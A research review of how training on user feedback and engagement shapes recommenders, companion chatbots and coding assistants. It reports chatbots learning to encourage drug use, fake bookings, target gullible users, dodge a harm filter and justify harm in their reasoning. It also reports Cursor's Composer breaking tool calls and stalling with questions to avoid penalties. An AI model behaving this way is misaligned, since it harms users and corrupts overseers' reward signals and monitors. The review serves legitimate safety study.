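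Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and quicker to learn. It also changed users' interests sooner and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused larger shifts than plain training above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below that level. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shifts here, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the site became so different that good recommendations on one were poor on another.

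Plain training changed the users too, because the simulation makes every recommendation influence them. Hiding an incentive to influence people does not stop the influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much remains. Their simulated users drift towards preferences that the recommender makes convenient, and some preferences make a user's choices more predictable and so easier to serve. The researchers scored the chosen items by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations:

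| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that their earlier selves would have disliked. The myopic one moved them in the same direction, but less. Penalising shifts may therefore protect users' preferences better than relying on myopic training. The penalty requires a model of how people's tastes would change anyway, which the researchers learned from simulated users rather than real ones. They also chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on the incentive to influence users, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

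Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show a long-term strategy in more detail. They define "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions to increase later engagement. Their recommender makes 30 suggestions, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing the opposing side's articles makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's.

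For a left-wing user, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users and did not use this strategy on centrists. A simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the most-clicked source earned similar reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy.

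Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a system changes the user, who is part of the environment, but not its own reward function, which still counts clicks the same way. Several of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues propose for reward function tampering therefore do not apply.

### Release decisions as an outer loop

A company that chooses checkpoints by how users behave over days or weeks may be running an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues did not study product releases, so this is an inference from the structure of their experiments. The candidate checkpoints would correspond to the population, the A/B test to the interval, and the release of the winner to the copying step. Even if each answer gets credit only for its own rating, a checkpoint that happens to make users easier to please could win the test.

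Meta's social chatbots come close to this arrangement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its reinforcement learning takes a fixed piece of conversation and optimises only the final response. But before settling on a new version, Meta randomly assigns users to the old or the new one and compares their engagement over a week. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people use the chatbots) and 19.4% in depth (how much active users use them).

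In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) studied longer-term engagement on Chai Research's app, which offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept talking, and used it to pick the best of several candidate replies. Systems that beat the previous record for conversation length went on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The approach increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Measuring retention required keeping each user with the same chatbot throughout. This is the reverse of context swapping, because if a chatbot changes its users in ways that make them return, the gain counts toward its own results.

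Other developers, including OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, also use A/B tests. But the selection pressure in such tests is probably weak. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and short intervals, whereas Meta tested eight versions in about nine months. Eight choices between an old and a new version convey at most eight bits of information, which is far too little to specify an elaborate plan for manipulating users. The tests could still favour a simple trait, such as ending every reply with a reason to come back.

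Another difference is that population-based training copies a winner's weights, while Meta's training starts from the company's general-purpose Llama 3.1 model. However, conversations with the released version feed into the next round and can pass on its habits. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model imitated earlier turns of the conversation, a small example of a system's outputs returning as its inputs.

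Whether a test can select for influencing users also depends on its length. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, warn that a short experiment does not always predict what happens once users have changed their behaviour. A one-week test cannot select for influence whose benefits take months to appear, but a longer test can. Large services can also detect tiny effects. For example, *SERM* (2026) reports a statistically significant rise of 0.0359% in 14-day retention from a new search model.

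Selection on lasting changes in users can also benefit them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured changes in people's readiness to interact with search ads. According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about this research, showing more ads raised revenue at first, but people learned to ignore them, and Google halved the advertising on mobile devices. Users' indifference cost Google money, but growing dependence on a companion chatbot could raise the metric its company tracks.

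A/B tests also catch models that exploit a faulty reward model. Version 12 of Meta's model had an unusually high win rate of 70.7% under a reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. The team then limited how hard it optimised against the reward model. Giving up such tests to avoid selecting for influence would therefore remove a useful check.

The engagement figures from Meta and Chai do not show whether users stayed because the answers were better or because the chatbot had changed them. A company could find out by comparing two similar groups of users, one that had used the new version for a month and one that had used the old version, after giving both groups the new version. Any difference in their behaviour would come from how the earlier month of use had changed them.

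### When the immediate reward contains the future

A company can also lose the protection through its choice of reward. If the tax company scores a January answer by whether the user returns in February, the training still looks myopic because each answer gets a single score, but that score depends on what the user does later. Recommender researchers are already working on rewards of this kind, for example in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

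Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar case with a language model that reviews invented loan applications. The model first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with more doubt. When training was myopic, so that each step got credit only for its own score, the model did not learn to do this. But the behaviour returned when the researchers scored the rewritten text by the decision a frozen model then made from it. The training was still myopic, but the score depended on an outcome the text could influence.

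Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend a design that relies on an overseer for foresight. The overseer judges in advance whether a step seems useful, so the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. They think the method is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

Much research on conversation is moving towards crediting a response for what happens later in the conversation. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes methods that optimise whole conversations instead of single responses. One option in *UserRL* (2025) credits each turn with its own reward plus discounted later rewards. Suppose an irritating first answer scores −0.2 and the next answer scores +1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first answer's credit rises from −0.2 to −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), the reward comes from the final outcome of the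 conversation.

Developers have good reasons to train on whole conversations instead of single replies. A tutor may need to ask a dull question now to give a better explanation later, and *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on preferences over entire conversations did better on teaching tasks than the usual training on human feedback. If credit stops at the end of each conversation, an answer in January still isn't rewarded for a rating in April. But within a conversation, training can reward an assistant for preparing a user early on to approve of what comes later.

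Even the strictest myopic training does not prevent manipulation that works within a single answer. One example is the mistaken "yes" about the rent. Another, from Farquhar and colleagues, is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe.

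## Experiments that train models on simulated user feedback

Williams and colleagues tested how easily a language model learns such short-term manipulation by training a chatbot on approval from simulated users. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, invent restaurant bookings and praise political violence.

### How the training worked

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with eight billion weights that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training had four steps:

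1. The current model talks to simulated users, whose situations are new in every round.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs-up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs-down".
4. An update makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

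By default, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round, which makes ten examples of each kind.

The update in step 4 uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Many other methods need people to compare two answers to the same prompt, and a thumbs-up button does not supply such comparisons. KTO needs only single answers with a good or bad label. For an answer y to a prompt x, it first measures how much more likely the new model is to write y than an earlier version was:

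r = log [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]

It then adjusts the weights to increase

σ(β(r − z)) if the label is thumbs-up

σ(β(z − r)) if the label is thumbs-down

Here z measures how far the new model has drifted overall from the earlier version, and β, set to 0.1, controls how much drift the method allows. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so KTO gains little from promoting an answer that is already much more likely than before. Williams and colleagues first tried a simpler method that only imitated the best conversations. It produced similar results more slowly and less reliably, which supports their view that the feedback, not KTO, causes the problem.

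The simulated user was usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its instructions described what the user wanted to hear. For a gameable user tempted to overspend, for example, they stated that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, 128,000 in all, for four settings:

| Setting | Situation | Variants | Opening situations | Conversation length in turns |
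|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | 12 | 76,800 | 1 |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | 4 | 12,800 | 2 |
| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to do something risky | 8 | 25,600 | 2 |
| Political-questions | A user asks for the chatbot's opinion in partisan language | 4 | 12,800 | 1 |

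Therapy-talk has twice as many situations per variant as the others because each variant comes in one version for gameable users and one for everyone else.

### What the model learned

In the first experiments, all users were gameable. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly every conversation, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

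In therapy-talk, the trained model told a chef who had once overdosed on heroin that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It also advised a pharmacist with a gambling problem on how to take medicine from work without anyone noticing.

In the booking-assistance task, the original model admitted technical problems and offered to try again. Users tended to rate these admissions poorly. After training, the model in one conversation confirmed a table for an anniversary dinner even though the restaurant's reservation system was down and the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In other conversations, it questioned whether the user should go at all or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed.

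Simulated users in action-advice were undecided about whether to take a risk. After the chatbot replied, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely the user was to take the risk, and the software used that estimate to draw the outcome at random. Users who took the risk reported enjoying it, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug would not make a huge difference.

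In political-questions, the original model already agreed with users a good deal. Training made it agree with even the most extreme views, and when a user asked whether change sometimes requires violence, the trained model praised Stalin.

The simulated users rated the trained models much higher:

| Setting | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
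| Booking-assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

These figures show how well the new behaviour paid, not how often it did harm.

KTO can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and the original model almost never recommended heroin. The model apparently learned to do so in small steps. Some acceptable answers are slightly more indulgent than others, and each round of training shifts the range of answers that the next round samples from.

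The habits sometimes spread to settings the model had not been trained on. The model trained on action-advice consistently lied about bookings, and its average rating in booking-assistance was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. Training on therapy-talk raised the rating in political-questions to 9.56, almost as high as training on political-questions did. But training on booking-assistance slightly lowered the rating in therapy-talk, from 4.30 to 3.87, so learning to hide failed bookings did not make the model eager to please in general.

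### When only 2% of users are gameable

Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups, because most people who tell a therapist about their drinking do not want encouragement to drink. One group, the gameable users, rewarded the chatbot for approving of their harmful wishes, and the other rewarded it for appropriate advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent.

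Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group while treating the other 98% properly. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. Both have the same history and send the same message. When notes about Mateo described him as open to feedback, the model suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When they described him as trusting the chatbot completely, it told him to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

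Averages hide this pattern. The paper gives the ratings of each group separately:

| Model | Rating by gameable users | Rating by other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

A company whose users were mostly of the second kind would quickly notice a problem with the model in the middle row, because those users hate it. The model in the last row pleases both groups, so its ratings may not reveal the problem. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating rises from 6.74 to 7.13, and only about a ninth of that increase comes from the gameable users. Reading conversations may not reveal the problem either, because a tester who reads 50 random ones has a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user.

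In their summary of the work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if very few of its training texts mention the city. Similarly, if 2% of a service's million rated conversations came from gameable users, that would be 20,000 conversations, which is plenty to learn from.

The model must also be able to tell gameable users from the others, and the evidence that it can is weaker. Going roughly by the ratings in the table, approving of a harmful wish gains about 4.3 points with a gameable user (8.61 instead of 4.30) and loses about 5.4 with anyone else (1.42 instead of 6.79). It therefore raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is gameable is above 5.4 / (4.3 + 5.4), or about 55%. When 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be about 60 times as common among them as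 among the others to reach that probability. A note calling the user gullible is easily that informative, since Claude wrote such notes only for gameable users. Real clues may be much weaker, although milder flattery could raise the expected rating at a lower probability.

Williams and colleagues did test other clues, but with half of the users gameable, so that even a modest clue was enough:

- The notes mentioned only a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the first group faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made it more careful at first.
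- There were no notes, but the two groups wrote noticeably different messages. The model again learned faster than in the original version.
- The messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to distinguish the groups when it had one reply, but did better with two, because it could observe how the user reacted to the first.
- The opening messages were identical. The model had to find out during the conversation, and often guessed wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

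The last result suggests that harmful behavior may extend to users who never rewarded it. Nobody tested subtle clues together with a 2% share, which is probably the combination closest to a real product.

Paid annotators are harder to target in this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot with a memory feature has a lot of information about its rater, because the rater is the user.

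### Remedies that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless answers. Adding this data slightly reduced harm in some settings but made little difference in therapy-talk, even when it accounted for 75% of the training examples.

It did improve the model's scores on standard tests. One test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. Another measures how much its opinion of a poem, argument or mathematical solution depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The third counts how often a model produces a toxic continuation of a sentence in 25 attempts. Lower scores are better on all three:

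| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

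By these scores, the therapy model trained with safety data looks safer than the original, although it still encouraged harmful wishes. The model that lied about bookings looks exactly like the original. The tests contain no failed bookings and no notes about dependent users, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

A reader of the summary asked whether developers could rerun the tests with each user's notes included. Williams and colleagues replied that this would be cheap enough to do periodically and would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

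The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a filter, to read each conversation before training and veto those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a longer list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and they failed in two ways.

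In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter recognised most of the bad conversations, but the model learned the bad behaviour anyway. By the end of training in therapy-talk, the filter was vetoing almost everything the model wrote. The researchers attribute this to the model extrapolating from borderline answers that the filter let through. Suppose a filter for the tax assistant deletes every answer saying that the rent is deductible, but keeps "many people feel it ought to be". If users rate the answer it keeps above a plain "no", training still moves the model towards "yes". Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough if slightly worse answers still get better ratings among the examples that remain.

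In booking-assistance and action-advice, the filter missed much of the bad behaviour. This surprised the researchers, because in booking-assistance the filter could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The filter did stop the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. When the ticket system for a film festival failed, the model warned a user that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer. A user who loses interest in the festival may never find out that the ticket system failed, whereas a user given a false confirmation would find out at the cinema.

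In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole. As long as the feedback rewards manipulation, suppressing one form leaves the incentive for another that is harder to see. An audience member suggested identifying gameable users and leaving their ratings out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the traits the model exploits sometimes appear in its reasoning. Excluding those ratings would not help with failed bookings, because no user has the information needed to catch the lie.

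### What the model wrote before answering

To see how the models justified their behaviour, Williams and colleagues gave one of them a scratchpad for private reasoning before each reply. They had trained this model on therapy-talk with 10% gameable users, without a scratchpad. They instructed it to state its goals and to keep asking why it had them.

The model's reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it planned to tell a man with a methamphetamine addiction that he needed a small dose to keep his job, and described validating him as its duty as a therapist. The researchers then wrote a case that ruled out any such excuse, in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would make the user die in agony. The model still recommended the drug, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". It advised against the drug in only one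 of 20 attempts.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that it can emerge in ordinary reinforcement learning even when training neither rewards nor penalises the reasoning itself. A developer who monitors a model's reasoning for bad intentions might therefore find only well-meaning explanations.

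The scratchpad also sometimes contained openly manipulative plans. In a rare example, the model wrote that it wanted to keep control over the user's life. This is weak evidence of a real motive, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and asking it for ever deeper motives may lead it to invent some. The published examples mention the user's needs and dependence and the chatbot's authority, but never ratings. They give no sign that the model understood where its reward came from, so the experiment shows that the model learned habits that earn reward, but not that it was trying to get reward.

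### Which behaviours count as tampering

Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" because "tampering" seemed wrong for their examples. They would keep that word for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing a user's values. In their view, the models mostly exploited flaws in how users give feedback and left the users themselves as they were. That fits some of the behaviours better than others:

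| Behaviour | How it raises the rating | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a harmful wish | The user already wanted approval | Exploits a poor measure |
| Agreeing with extreme politics | The user already held the view | Exploits a poor measure |
| Inventing a booking | The user rates a false picture of events | Tampers with the information behind the reward |
| Talking the user out of booking | The user stops wanting the thing that failed | Closest to feedback tampering |
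| Encouraging a risky act | The user acts, enjoys it and rates later replies higher | Borderline |

The first two behaviours don't depend on changing the user. The ratings are sincere, and the mistake is to treat approval as a measure of good advice. Inventing a booking is different because the company assumes that users know whether they have a table, and the lie makes that assumption false. This counts as tampering under the test that Everitt and colleagues propose, even though the user's standards stay the same.

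When the chatbot talks a user out of a booking, it changes the standard it is judged by, if only slightly and for one evening. Encouraging a risky act is harder to classify, because the chatbot changes the user's situation and the user then honestly reports feeling good. A company that wanted its users to feel good would call this a success, but a company that wanted the ratings to measure the quality of advice would now be measuring the user's mood instead.

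No model modified the software that computed the scores. The simulated users existed for only one or two exchanges, so the experiments could not show slow changes in users. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and the models were not much more harmful than with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve.

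### How far the results apply to real users

The most obvious objection is that the researchers built in the result. They told the simulated users to like approval of harmful plans, and the model learned to give it. They also made the booking tool fail every time and risky choices always lead to good experiences. In a product whose booking tool fails once in a thousand attempts, a model would have far fewer chances to learn to lie about failures. The researchers also trained on user ratings alone or with some safety data, whereas companies such as OpenAI combine several reward signals.

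Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the design are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. They argue that it is enough if a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. Some would, they say, because people like to hear that they are right, rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. The objection also applies less to the other findings, since nobody instructed the model to target a minority or to find a way around the filter.

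Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini judged how harmful most of the conversations were, and the filtering experiments showed that it often misses subtle manipulation. The true rates in booking-assistance and action-advice may therefore be higher than the measured ones.

The main model was small even by 2024 standards. The researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in all of them. They tuned these runs less carefully and regard the results as a lower bound. But even the largest of these models is much weaker than today's leading systems. A stronger model might resist learning harmful behaviour because its safety training is better, or it might be better at identifying users who can be flattered. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

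Testing on real users would have been expensive and, with topics such as addiction, hard to justify ethically. The researchers instead cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them. They consider its results conservative because paid evaluators should be harder to game than users. But the models in that study learned to convince people that wrong answers were right, which resembles the invented bookings more than the advice about heroin.

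Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive, but it does not show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users does not show that such training was the cause either, because it was not a controlled experiment.

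*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) later compared simulated users with real ones on a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a customer. The same agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82.4–84.4% of users played by leading chat models. Such models are trained to be helpful, so they make unusually clear and cooperative customers. With simulators trained on human conversations, the agent's success rates were within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users.

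This matters for the booking experiment, where a standard chat model played the customer. A cooperative customer may accept a false confirmation when an impatient person would ask for a booking number. In therapy-talk the direction of the error is less clear, because the instructions largely determined what the simulated users liked. Phan and colleagues trained their agents to complete tasks, so they did not test whether better simulators reduce feedback gaming. They also describe a 2026 study by Suh and colleagues that varied only the simulated user when training an assistant, then tested the resulting assistants on 283 people. The same design would suit an experiment on gaming.

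El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, use simulated audiences to study misalignment that emerges when language models compete for approval. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates users who choose among several models, each of which then adapts to feedback from its own users. One comparison shuffles the feedback among users, so that a model no longer adapts to the politics of the people who chose it. Another gives every model the average feedback of the whole population. Averaging feedback this way would stop a model from drifting towards the politics of its own users, but it would not have protected the gameable 2% of users in therapy-talk, whose ratings were already pooled with everyone else's.

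A more promising remedy is to collect users' ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for making users expect a good outcome, whether or not one follows. Its method simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. In the booking example, the couple would rate the chatbot after arriving at the restaurant and finding no table. The method depends on an accurate simulation, and it works less well for political questions, because a user who hears only agreement may never encounter an outcome that proves the chatbot wrong.

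*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses how to measure manipulation that assistants aim at vulnerable users, which the standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few users can also manipulate a shared model, planting false information in it through their ratings alone.

None of these later studies repeats the original experiment with a leading model, repeated rounds of training on real users' ratings, and a separate check on how the model treats the most vulnerable users. Companies that already retrain on user feedback have the data for such a check. They would need to compare the model's behaviour before and after each update for different groups of users, not just on average.

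## Coding assistants retrained on their users' actions every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. In 2025 and 2026 it retrained the models in two commercial products several times a day, with rewards based on what programmers did with the models' output. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Cursor's own engineers and business partners, who chose which results and failures to publish.

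### When an autocomplete model should stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer can accept a suggested edit by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that the model handled over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions distract people, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. An early version of GitHub's Copilot used a separate small model for this, which estimated a score from 11 features of the situation and suppressed any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor trained Tab itself to hold back. In the simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

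0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing the suggestion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Stay silent |
| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 60% | +0.35 | Show it |

Tab is not given the value of p, but Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that it learns to estimate p internally, or at least whether p exceeds 25%, because a policy that didn't would get less reward.

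A model could easily hack the simplified rule by splitting its edits into fragments. An edit with a 90% chance of acceptance earns 0.65 on average, but three fragments of it, each with the same chance, would earn 1.95 in total. The reward that Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of a suggestion, which could remove this advantage, and for suggestions that jump to another place in the code.

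The update is only accurate for suggestions from the model being trained, so after each update Cursor has to give the new checkpoint to users and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain was almost entirely in fewer unwanted suggestions.

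This may not have required a live reward channel. GitHub trains a similar Copilot feature on editing sessions recorded by volunteers inside the company and, more recently, on scores from a large reasoning model. According to figures GitHub published in November 2025, the feature's May 2025 release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions again stayed about the same. This shows that a company can make an assistant less intrusive without rewarding it for each user's reaction, though we can't tell from these figures which method works better because the two products started from different baselines.

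### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes requests in ordinary language and searches code, edits files and runs commands to carry them out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains it on live use through reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor's main reason for this is that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. Phan and colleagues found a gap between real and simulated customers, which supports this reasoning.

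Each cycle works as follows:

1. People use the current checkpoint, and software in their editors records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from these sessions and converts the responses into reward signals.
3. A training run calculates how to change all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
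5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

The whole process takes about five hours. This speed keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that the model in training is identical or nearly identical to the one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues see a greater risk with older data of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. User reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

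Cursor has not published the full reward. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from spring 2026, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about what the model produced. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures Cursor uses to compare versions of its software. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's next messages and judges whether the user was satisfied. Starting on the next feature is a good sign, and pasting in an error report is a bad one. The live reward may use similar signals.

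In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time training had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. The first two measures may also overlap with the reward. If they do, the test shows that training increased what it rewarded, which is weaker evidence that the code got better.

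The live loop only adjusts a model that already works well. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, most of the reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for the training, gave one reason in the same interview as Cassano. In a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a real request yields a single attempt. A bad attempt at a real request also wastes the user's time. Cassano added that people won't use a poor model, so it would get no feedback to learn from.

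Cursor may train on users' code, prompts and actions only if they have turned off a setting called Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. These users' reactions then shape a model that other users also use.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two exploits that emerged during Composer's live training. Both resemble Tab's option to make no suggestion, which earns a reward of exactly 0 and so scores higher than any suggestion users will probably reject. Cursor gave Tab that option on purpose but left Composer similar options by mistake.

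The first involved tool calls, the structured requests Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples in which a call was malformed and failed, and Composer learned to produce malformed calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Those failures then never reached the training data as negative examples.

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a one-in-five chance of completing some difficult task. An honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken tool call does better, scoring 0 because the software discards the example. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If they score −1, the honest attempt is the better choice again.

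In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it gets no penalty for code it hasn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

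They don't explain the quirk, but a common training technique could produce such a spiral. Suppose Composer makes three kinds of edit equally often, which succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and training compares each edit with the average one. The average is 70%, so training discourages the 50% kind. Composer asks questions instead, which have no score and so never fall below the average. The remaining edits now average 80%, so training discourages the 70% kind too.

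The team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. They don't describe the change, but it can't have been as simple as penalising every question. Lee Robinson of Cursor explains in *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) that users differ in how often they want an agent to push back or ask for clarification, and that the company now tests whether its models judge this well.

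The broken tool calls are closer to reward tampering. Cursor's engineers presumably assumed that examples with invalid calls were noise they could safely drop, and the model's behaviour made that assumption false. This counts as tampering by the test that Everitt and colleagues propose, but it is a mild case because Composer did not alter the filter, which worked as written. The clarifying questions are ordinary reward hacking. The software counted every edit correctly, but the rule scored avoiding work as highly as doing nothing wrong. Neither exploit depended on deceiving or flattering users.

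The update rule can produce both behaviours without the intent or understanding that Cursor's wording suggests. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the first trick and broke its calls "deliberately", and that it asked questions "recognizing that it wouldn't get punished". When an attempt at a difficult task fails, training makes similar attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so the alternatives become more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalises. The model needs only some ability to recognise difficult tasks, much as Tab needs some ability to recognise suggestions that users will reject.

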